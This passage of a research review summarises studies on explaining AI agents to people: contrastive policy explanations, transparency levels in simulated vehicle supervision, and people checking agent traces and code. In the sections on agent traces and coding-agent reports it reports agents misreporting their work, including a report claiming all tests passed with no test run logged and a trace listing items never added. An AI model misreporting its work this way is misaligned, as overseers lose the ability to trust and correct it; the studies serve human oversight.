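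### Complete and contrastive descriptions of a policy

To explain a whole policy, a program has to describe what the agent does in every situation. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two ways of doing this for an agent in a 20-by-20 maze. The complete explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's action in every situation. The contrastive explanation gave an action only where the agent acted differently from a player called Alice, and otherwise read "same as Alice". Participants had already memorized Alice's rule, which was to go up if the vertical position was below 10, go down otherwise, and stay put if the way was blocked.

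The contrastive explanation's tree and this rule together determine the agent's action everywhere, so despite its name, the explanation was not partial for someone who remembered the rule. "Complete" in this experiment means that the explanation is sufficient without the rule.

The researchers varied the length of the explanations separately from their type. Small trees had four or five possible endings, and large ones had nine or ten. Each policy had one tree of each type, in one of four size combinations. Participants looked at a tree and a marked square and predicted the agent's next action. Of the 87 people who took part, the researchers kept the 51 who passed the practice questions within two tries. They told participants to put accuracy before speed and used response time as the main measure.

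| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster with | p-value for time | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | 0.052 | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | 0.004 | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | < 0.001 | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | 0.68 | 84% | 92% |

Participants also rated small complete trees as easier than contrastive trees of either size. Recalling Alice's rule may have taken extra effort, even though 98% of participants correctly answered a question about it halfway through.

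The complete trees therefore did better on at least one measure when they were the same size as the contrastive trees or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. The evidence that they did no worse is weaker, because none of the differences in accuracy was significant and the small contrastive trees had an 8-point lead over the large complete ones. That lead could be chance or a real advantage that the study was too small to confirm.

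The result may also not apply to contrasts with something people know well. Participants had learned Alice's rule only minutes before, whereas a nurse who hears that the robot follows the usual medicine round except on Sundays has nothing new to memorize. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to do relatively better when the complete explanation is very large, but even the large trees in their study fitted comfortably on a screen.

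### Why length and completeness need separate tests

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* reports a grid-world study in which selective explanations saved people time but, at first glance, seem to have reduced their understanding. One hundred Mechanical Turk workers rated seven kinds of explanation for routes on three maps. A square counted as critical if the choice of move there made a large enough difference to the route. In the published example, moving east from one square leaves an expected 5.7 squares to go, while moving south leaves 9.7.

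People rated the selective explanations lower for understanding and trust than a full list of moves, and preferred the full list. The study measured understanding with ratings on a five-point scale, so it doesn't show that people became worse at judging or predicting routes. The statistical tests treat 2,100 ratings from 100 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

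The selective explanation also included information missing from the full list. The published example leaves out three of the seven moves but adds that all other decisions lead to equivalent routes. Readers learn more from the full list if they want to follow the robot from square to square, but more from the selective explanation if they want to know whether a different turn would have been shorter.

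Length was also a poor guide to reading time. In the published example, the full list has 49 words, the selective explanation has 39, and a third version, which adds reasons to the selective explanation, has 75. Yet people in the study spent much less time on explanations of the third kind than on full lists.

The corridor example could be used to test length and completeness separately. Two groups of commanders could be told that the middle corridor is clear. One group would also learn that the north corridor is blocked, and the other that the storeroom door is blocked. Both explanations have two facts, but only the one about the north corridor is complete, so a difference between the groups' judgments would be due to completeness. A third group could receive all four facts. That explanation is also complete, so comparing this group with the one told about the north corridor would show the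 effect of length.

The test would also need some maps on which the robot's plan is not optimal. For example, the north corridor could be clear, but the robot could take the middle one because of a planning error. People could then no longer succeed by answering "optimal" whenever they receive an explanation.

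## Operator simulations with stepwise increases in transparency

When Chakraborti and colleagues tested explanations on people playing a robot's commander, every plan worked, so trusting the robot was always safe. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested explanations when some plans are wrong. In their experiments, a person supervises several simulated vehicles while a software agent proposes plans. The researchers vary how much the agent explains and count how often people accept good plans and reject bad ones.

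### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a scheme from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) bases it on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes three stages in knowing what is going on: noticing things, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The scheme has three matching levels of information about an agent. Level 1 is its current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

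In an invented example, an agent has to send a drone to look at a parked truck at night.

| Level | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| 1 | Send Drone B to the north gate. |
| 2 adds | Drone A is closer but has no night camera. |
| 3 adds | Drone B should arrive in six minutes and has about an 80% chance of identifying the truck. The wind forecast is uncertain. |

Different levels expose different mistakes. Suppose technicians fitted Drone A with a night camera this morning and nobody updated the agent. An operator who knows about the camera can spot the mistake from the reason given at level 2, but not from level 1. If the truck is leaving in five minutes, the reason at level 2 is still true, but the operator needs the arrival time at level 3 to see that the plan is useless.

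In Endsley's theory, each stage builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues don't require their levels to build on each other, and they suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposal and its expected outcome. But experiments usually add each level to the previous ones, so they can't show whether level 3 would help without level 2. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model to teams in which the person and the agent need to understand each other.

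### Scoring acceptances and rejections

Chen and colleagues sort an operator's decisions by whether the agent was right:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| Agent is wrong | Misuse | Proper disuse |

They also allow for an operator who rejects a wrong plan and replaces it with another wrong one, which they simply call an error.

A good explanation should increase both proper use and proper disuse. One row of the table can be misleading on its own, because someone who rejects everything never misuses the agent. Chen and colleagues also stress that they don't expect transparency to raise trust, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. They expect more information to increase workload because there is more to read, although an agent can offset some of this by doing calculations the operator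 would otherwise do.

### Managing several unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested different levels of transparency on people who commanded several kinds of unmanned vehicle on missions. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews this experiment and similar ones. People generally performed better when the agent gave its reasons. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the extra information did not seem to affect response times or reported workload. Trust rose only when the agent showed its uncertainty as well as its reasons, and people also found the system more usable then.

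Other experiments found different effects of showing uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated another interface for managing unmanned vehicles. Showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, even though people performed better and relied more on its key parts. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that adding uncertainty did not increase trust any further. An average trust rating may miss the effect, since trust can become better calibrated while the average stays the same.

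### A convoy with an unreliable guide

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, report two experiments, each with 60 people with an average age of about 21. Participants guided a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle along a planned route through a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible dangers ahead, such as a bomb or dense fog. A commander sent text messages confirming that a danger was real or reporting that it had cleared.

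Whenever the convoy approached a marked area, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour. It made six recommendations in each half-hour mission, and two were wrong because the commander's messages meant that the convoy should stay on its original route. Over three missions, each participant received 12 good recommendations and 6 wrong ones. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for hostile targets, answer questions about what they had passed, and ignore messages meant for other units.

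The experiments were between-subjects, with 20 people in each group. In the first experiment, one group learned only that the agent recommended a detour. A second group also got the reason, as in "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" (an IED is an improvised bomb). The third group got the reason and how many hours old the report behind it was. The three versions vary only how much of its reasoning the agent gives, and none includes an expected outcome, so they don't match the three levels of the model.

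| Average in the first experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People who saw the reason accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as those who didn't (p = 0.001). The published averages and spreads imply a large effect (Cohen's d of about 1.1). Adding the age of the report undid much of this gain (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues did not directly compare the group that saw both the reason and the age with the group that saw no reason. Their figures give a p-value of about 0.4 for that comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving the reason with the age was better than giving no reason.

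The reason probably helped people work out which message to remember. To reject a wrong detour, they had to connect it to something the commander had written earlier, and a message that names the danger makes that connection easier. The reason did not just make people more suspicious, because they rejected hardly any more of the good suggestions.

The benefit looks smaller in the overall scores because most of the suggested detours were good and nearly everyone accepted those. Accepting every detour would have given 12 correct answers out of 18. The three groups averaged 14.1, 15.7 and 14.7, and the difference between the first two narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

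People who saw the reason without the age made the fewest mistakes and gave the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than those of people who also saw the age (p = 0.029). Chen and colleagues warned about this pattern, because an agent that is wrong a third of the time doesn't deserve a high trust rating.

### Why the age of the report may have hurt

The last group's problem was more likely a lack of instructions than too much reading. The extra information was just a number of hours, and nobody told participants what to do with it. A six-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date, or the bomb might still be there. Wright and colleagues acknowledge the lack of instructions as a possible limitation and suggest that the ambiguity led people to defer to the agent.

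*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), an analysis of eye movements by the same researchers, instead concludes that people who saw the most information were probably overwhelmed by its amount or type. The workload ratings in the first convoy experiment don't fit this explanation well. Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the groups. On individual items, people who saw the age of the report rated time pressure at 46 out of 100 and frustration at 34 on average, compared with 62 and 49 for those who saw only the reason. They also did better on questions about what the convoy had passed (p = 0.019). Wright and colleagues think these people may have neglected the route decisions and paid more attention to their surroundings, which would explain both results without overload.

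An agent could interpret the information's age for the operator. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others in which colors showed how reliable each piece of information was, with green for reliable, yellow for partly reliable and red for poor. Age was one factor that lowered reliability. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less for people who had the colors than for people who had the same decision aid without them. Nobody has compared colors with a plain number of hours in the convoy task, so it is a guess that colors would have prevented the extra mistakes.

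### More information on the map

In the second convoy experiment, the map also showed dangers on the suggested detour. The agent's reasons were therefore longer, covering every danger on both routes and how much weight the agent had given each one. The last group again also saw how old the reports were.

This time the reasons made little difference. People without reasons accepted an average of 1.0 wrong suggestions out of 6, people with reasons accepted 0.9, and the group that saw the age of the reports again did worst, at 1.5. None of the differences was significant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding reasons runs from about 0.8 fewer wrong acceptances to 0.6 more, which rules out an improvement of two like the one in the first experiment. There was also little room for improvement, because people without reasons already accepted few wrong suggestions.

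Wright and colleagues conclude that giving people more information about their surroundings can reduce complacency even when the agent gives no reasons. For wrong suggestions this is true. People without reasons accepted 3.25 in the first experiment and about 1 in the second (p < 0.001). But they also became much worse at accepting good suggestions, as these percentages, calculated from the published averages, show:

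| Suggestions accepted | First experiment, good | First experiment, wrong | Second experiment, good | Second experiment, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 93% | 54% | 69% | 17% |
| Reason | 91% | 19% | 68% | 15% |
| Reason and age | 94% | 44% | 74% | 25% |

A large gap between the two percentages means that people could tell good suggestions from wrong ones. Without reasons, the gap grew from 39 points in the first experiment to 52 in the second, so the fuller map helped people who were given no reasons. With reasons, it shrank from 72 points to 53. The best combination in either experiment was a simple map and a short reason. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the second experiment had less misuse and more disuse. All three of its groups also had lower average scores out of 18 than the matching groups in the first.

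The comparison is limited because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. Only the map changed for the groups given no reasons, but for the others the agent's messages also grew longer, and the decision became harder because people had to weigh dangers on two routes. Any of these differences could have caused the drop.

Longer messages didn't raise reported workload either. Average NASA-TLX scores were 67 without reasons, 63 with reasons and 61 with reasons and the age of the reports, and these differences were not significant. People's pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were slightly smaller in the two groups that saw reasons (p = 0.045). Perhaps reading how the agent weighed the dangers was easier than doing all the weighing alone. On the second task, however, people who saw the age of the reports spotted significantly fewer hostile targets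 than the other two groups, even though their workload ratings were the lowest.

Performance also varied with cognitive ability. In the first experiment, among participants who saw only the reason, those who were good at mentally rotating objects made better route decisions than the rest (p = 0.017). The other two groups showed no such difference. In the second experiment, participants with lower working memory accepted more wrong suggestions (p = 0.029). The first result comes from splitting a group of 20 in two, so it needs to be replicated before designers rely on it.

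### How often transparency helped

Bhaskara's review covers five studies, including earlier papers on the convoy task.

| Measure | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|
| Performance | Generally better with reasons, but worse with further information in the convoy task |
| Response time | No clear effect |
| Reported workload | No clear effect |
| Situation awareness | One study: better with reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when uncertainty was included |
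| Trust | Inconsistent |
| Usability | Inconsistent |

The review's suggestion that too much information may overwhelm operators rests on weak evidence. The drop in performance comes from the convoy task, where the extra information was the age of a report, and the result for situation awareness comes from a single study. Chen also co-wrote most of the studies, so they are not very independent of one another.

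In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, a study from outside this group, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret information from an agent that steers a ship away from collisions and shallow water. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that in tests in this setting, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

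The lack of an effect on workload is therefore one of the more consistent findings, but it has at least three possible explanations. The extra text may have been too short to affect workload, the reasons may have saved people as much effort as they took to read, or the questionnaire may have missed a real increase. The convoy experiments provide some support for each explanation.

### What the simulations add and leave out

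Because the researchers know which suggestions are wrong, they can measure misuse (accepting wrong suggestions) and disuse (rejecting good ones) separately. Both measures matter in the second convoy experiment, which would look like a clear success on misuse alone and a clear failure on disuse alone. A second task can similarly show that an explanation takes attention away from other work.

Participants were under little time pressure when deciding whether to accept a suggestion. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge it, which everyone managed, and the simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it. They took about 8 seconds on average to decide in the first experiment and 12 in the second, but they could have taken much longer. They were under pressure mainly to notice and remember the commander's messages while watching the cameras. An operator whose convoy keeps moving while they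 decide might skip a long explanation.

Wrong suggestions were also far more common than most people would tolerate in a working system. Wright and colleagues note that consistently reliable systems encourage overtrust. An operator who has seen a hundred good suggestions in a row may stop reading the reasons, and a short explanation that worked well here might then have no effect. Testing this would require many more suggestions per person, with only a few wrong ones.

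The agent also made only one kind of mistake, recommending a detour that the commander's messages had made unnecessary. A participant who knew the agent's reason could compare it with those messages. But a planner can also start from correct facts and choose badly, for example by giving too much weight to fog and too little to a bomb. Participants could not detect that from a one-line reason. They might from the weights in the second experiment, but the researchers did not test this type of mistake separately.

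Participants could only accept or reject a detour, so the experiments didn't test whether an explanation helps someone repair a plan. They also didn't have to predict what the agent would do next, which would have been easy because it always recommended a detour. Participants did answer some questions about why the convoy was on its current route. In the first experiment, people who had seen the agent's reasons did not answer these significantly better than people who hadn't, although they accepted far fewer wrong suggestions. The reasons may have helped them decide without improving their understanding of the situation afterwards.

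## Finding errors in a record of an agent's actions

In the convoy experiments, people could reject a bad detour without saying what was wrong with it. Someone who has to repair an agent, or decide which jobs to give it, also needs to know where it goes wrong. They often have to work this out from a record of what the agent did. Researchers have tested how well people do this with game-playing agents and, more recently, with agents that browse the web or write code.

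### A fault that nobody could see from play

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) deliberately gave some agents a fault. They trained agents to copy an expert program in three Atari games. Some agents saw extra pixels at the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. All the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by their behavior, but an agent that relied on the hints would probably fail without them.

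The researchers looked for the fault with saliency maps. In the tank game, the program made these maps by changing one object at a time. Greydanus and colleagues instead blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how much the agent's scores for its possible actions changed:

S = ½ Σ (score before − score after)², summed over the actions.

If blurring a patch changes the scores of two actions by 3 and 1 and doesn't change the others, the patch gets ½ × (9 + 1) = 5. The hint pixels stood out on the maps of the agents that used them.

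Thirty-one students then watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (right) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Seven more students were right with the maps than without. Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test, and the result of one would depend on how many students changed their answers in each direction. An exact paired test gives p = 0.016 if seven students switched to the right answer and none switched away from it, but p = 0.09 if ten switched to it and three switched away. Students also always saw the maps second, so some may have improved just by watching the videos again.

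With the maps, 21 students said the faulty agent relied mainly on the hint pixels, but only 18 chose the other agent as more robust. At least three students therefore noticed the wrong cue without concluding that it made the agent less robust.

Saliency maps suit this fault unusually well because it involved a particular place on the screen. They may be less useful when an agent looks at the right things but weighs them badly, as the tank agent did with its exaggerated penalties for hitting friends.

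Other researchers have tried different aids on game agents. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Olson and others with a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. People looked at altered game scenes in which the agent would have acted differently, and the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. *ASQ-IT* (2023) tested a tool that lets people search an agent's behavior for particular moments, such as when a simulated car is in a certain lane just below another car. Eight students looked for faults with this tool and five with a fixed summary. According to Rachum and colleagues, searching helped people identify faulty behavior, but a comparison group of five is too small to show by how much.

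### Reading the same record with and without a procedure

Changing how people work through an explanation can help them find faults, as can adding detail. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) gave all 65 participants the same explanation and varied how they worked through it. The participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but no training in AI. They watched an agent lose a game built in StarCraft II, in which two players buy troops that fight in two lanes.

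The agent chose its moves with a search tree, a branching diagram of what might happen next. Participants saw five of the 20 moves it had considered at a decision point: the best two, the middle one and the worst two. For each, the diagram showed the enemy's expected reply, the situation the agent predicted, another round of moves, and the agent's estimated chance of winning.

The diagrams for two decision points contained ten bugs. These came from the agent's own mistakes, though the researchers exaggerated those that were too subtle. In one, the agent estimated that it had more than a 99% chance of winning if it bought one marine and a 0.1% chance if it bought two. In another, it predicted that the enemy would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy's only suitable building could produce just one.

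One group followed an after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army developed to assess people's decisions. Both groups predicted the agent's move, watched it, and wrote down what the agent had done. The review group also wrote why they thought it had done this and what they would change. They then had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another, and answer similar questions about every problem they found. They could also label the problems. The other group could move around the diagram freely.

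| Average per person | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (share of reports that matched a bug) | 18% | 12% |

The difference in recall was large (Cohen's d = 1.12, p < 0.0001), and the difference in precision was medium (d = 0.51, p = 0.046). Reporting more problems at random would not have raised precision. The share of bugs found rose about threefold with the review. Khanna and colleagues write that the review made people almost six times as likely to find a given bug, but that figure is an odds ratio.

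The experiment can't show which part of the procedure helped. The review group had to look at each row systematically, answer more questions and think of labels, and they spent significantly more time on both decision points. People whose labels referred to game concepts, arithmetic or the agent's reasoning found more bugs (r = 0.46 to 0.54), but this may be because people who understood a bug were better able to name it. Workload ratings did not differ significantly, though 14 of the 65 participants did not complete the questionnaire.

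Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the bugs, and most of their reports were false alarms. The session lasted two hours, everyone knew the agent would lose, and their only job was to find problems. A nurse checking a robot's plan between patients would have less time and no warning that anything was wrong.

### A long record of browsing

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent's work in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace, the record it shows the user, lists the planned steps, describes each action and includes screenshots. The user can collapse a group of actions into a short summary. The researchers ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

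They first studied the ordinary trace. Participants ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could watch the agent, change its plan or take over the browser. Among attempts that didn't hit technical problems or run out of time, the result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza task, five of ten for the appetizer task and ten of twelve for the aquarium task.

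In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. The researchers counted such an assumption as an error only if the participant had asked for something different, so the count of ten favors the agent.

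The trace was long and sometimes wrong. In the failed pizza attempt, it recorded that the agent had added three items to the order. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. More detail of this kind would not have helped, because the record was inaccurate.

Nine of the 12 participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to relate to meaningful steps. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Participants always had a trace, so the study does not show how much having one helped. The error counts also combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to catch or correct them.

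### Three ways to shorten the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary justified the answer in a few sentences, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. For a question about the price of a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covers only Friday trains.

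Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, judged whether the agent's answers were right. They could also reply that they had too little information, and the researchers counted that reply as correct for some questions. The full trace was always available.

| | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
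| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People given the specification also accepted every right answer, so it did not just make them more suspicious. However, they took longer and turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore have come from the extra checking.

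A bigger problem is that each summary had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the specification may have done better because its two errors were easier to spot. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Even if the questions had been equally hard and the judgments independent, the margin of error on the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the specification would be about 28 points.

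The researchers also wrote the summaries and marked the screenshots by hand. A program might choose less useful requirements or overlook an important assumption, and this study does not show how well people would do with the program's output.

### Linking a checklist to the full trace

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the trace itself. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot.

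Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced which questions went with which interface. People had about five minutes per question and could search the web themselves.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
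| Time per question | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people rejected no right answers with it, whereas they rejected two with the ordinary trace.

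When people caught an error, they did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface. This could save a lot of time for someone who checks many answers, but the confidence interval includes zero, so the evidence for a speedup is weak.

The rise in misplaced confidence is the more worrying result. With the ordinary trace, people were much more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.05 on average) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the new interface, their confidence averaged 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones. Feeling unsure would therefore have been a useful sign of what to double-check with the ordinary trace, but not with the new interface.

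This result also needs replication. It comes from 11 wrongly accepted answers with each interface, and the calculation treats them as independent although some came from the same people. Its confidence interval barely excludes zero, and the other eight that the researchers report all include zero.

The hand-made annotations may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a green tick, which they suggest may have reassured people. A separate program that checked each requirement against the website might have shown a red cross instead, but the researchers did not test one.

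### Why a sensible process can hide a mistake

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the common ways of describing an agent's work give people either too little detail or too much to find its mistakes. A summary of the process can look reasonable even when the agent carried out a step badly. A complete list of actions contains the mistake, but is so long that people miss it or don't read that far.

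In the aquarium task, for example, the agent's method is to look up the prices, add up the daily tickets for four visits and subtract the cost of annual passes. This method is sensible even if the agent guesses the youth price, so someone who checks only the method will find nothing wrong. The hospital robot's four-step plan has the same weakness because it leaves out the open tray.

Participants' comments fit this explanation. In the comparison of the three summaries, half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable or logical. Participants also caught the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which focused most on the process. But each summary came with different questions, so the comparison can't confirm the explanation. A direct test would give people the same faulty answers with either a summary of the process or the full list of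 actions, and record whether those with the full list read the line containing the fault.

Information about the process was still useful. People sometimes found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step they would have taken, and some felt lost when the specification separated the facts from the order of events. The researchers therefore linked the specification to the trace instead of replacing the trace with it.

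Some faults don't appear in any list of actions because they are things the agent failed to do. It may have overlooked a better source or stopped searching too early. In the last study, every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one question. A list of assumptions can reveal some of these gaps, but only if its author has noticed them.

Agents' own summaries may make the problem worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analyzed 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. A typical session contained 59 actions, and the final report made about four claims. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

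The researchers also compared each report with the agent's stated plan and with the log of its actions. When the agent had followed its plan, the report tended to resemble the log. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan (Spearman correlation 0.55). A developer reading such a report may therefore see a tidy process that differs from what happened. In one session, all the tests had passed according to the report, but the log contained no test run.

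This analysis supports part of the proposed explanation, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not test whether the reports misled anyone. They also sorted actions into only six broad types, such as reading files and running commands, so a report could match the log by action type and still describe the wrong file.

### Passing checks and misplaced confidence

A larger experiment also found high confidence in faulty work, although it did not vary the amount of explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one written requirement.

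Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and run the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

The time people spent was a better guide to success. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the difference could be time spent on the repair. People also rated their checking as more thorough when they succeeded (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.49), so asking how carefully someone checked may reveal more than asking how sure they are.

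A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = 0.046). Task difficulty varied greatly, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but it is still uncertain because one group had only 11 cases.

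Passing checks, like the green ticks in the web-browsing study, show people that the work has met some requirements. They may also distract people from requirements that nobody has checked. Testing this would require a group that worked on the same defects without seeing any check results.

### Layered summaries for developers

If short summaries hide faults and full traces are too long, one compromise is to let people start with a summary and open the details they need. Two small studies with preliminary results have tried this with developers and other people who build systems of several cooperating agents.

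*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the record into three layers. The top layer shows the agents' plans, how they changed, and which actions succeeded or failed. The middle layer lists the operations within an action, such as opening a web page, and the bottom layer contains the original log. Twelve developers diagnosed one failed task with this tool and another with the log in chronological order. They had 20 minutes for each, and the researchers balanced the assignment of tasks to tools.

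Developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with the layers and 2.25 with the plain log (p < 0.05). With the layers, they were more confident (4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.42) and reported less workload. The layers seemed especially helpful for finding bad plans and skipped actions, which can be hard to see in a long log because the relevant entries may be far apart.

However, Sheng and colleagues had no definitive list of failures, so they could not tell how many of the reports were correct. Participants in Khanna and colleagues' experiment also reported more problems when they used the after-action review, but there the researchers could show that most reports did not match a known bug. Sheng and colleagues asked developers for evidence of each failure, which may have discouraged guesses but does not replace such a list. Every task in their study had also failed, so it could not show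 whether the tool leads people to see faults in good work.

Developers agreed with one another more often when they used the layers. All three people who examined a case reported the same failures 58% of the time with the layers and 20% with the plain log. They may have found real failures more reliably, or they may have followed the same labels. The tool takes some of those labels from the agents' assessments of their own progress, which can be wrong. One participant opened the details and saw that the agents had counted a repeated search as progress although it had found nothing new. The layers are meant to be used this way, but the study did not measure how often people opened the details.

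In *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that turns the log into an interactive flowchart. A language model evaluates the result of each task and gives reasons, and users can comment on the results and change the agents' instructions. Eight people from the researchers' organization used both this tool and a combination of raw logs and a commercial monitoring program to improve two deliberately faulty systems, one for web page design and one for academic writing.

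Participants rated the new tool higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. The study did not measure how quickly or accurately they found errors, though Wang and colleagues plan to do so. Some participants copied parts of the language model's reasons into their corrections, and one described its feedback as sometimes more thorough than their own. Copying them could save time when the model is right. The researchers would have to include some faulty judgments to find out whether people notice when it is wrong.

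Participants in this study liked the flowchart more than any other feature. In the web-browsing study, participants caught errors least often with a flowchart, so the high ratings are poor evidence that the flowchart helps people find errors.

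## Correcting plans and helping robots recover

Someone who spots a mistake in a plan still has to work out what to do instead. A nurse who sees the hospital robot's medicine on the open tray can correct the plan only if they know about the refrigerated drawer. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people had to fix the defects they found, but everyone had the same information, so the results don't show whether an explanation would have helped. To find out, researchers need to give people different explanations but the same tools for making repairs. Some experiments have done this, while others gave the people who got more explanation extra tools as well.

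### Explaining why a robot has stopped

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed people a simulated robot that was supposed to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden or too far away, and each reason had one right fix. People watched animations of the robot's last actions, saw the final scene from three angles, named the cause and suggested a fix.

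Everyone first judged six failures without an explanation, then twelve more. For those twelve, one group still had no explanation, and the other four groups had different kinds:

| Content | Example, slightly reworded |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden. |
| Failed action and history | The robot scanned the objects here but could not find the right one. |
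| Failed action, context and history | The robot scanned the objects here but could not find the right one because it is hidden. |

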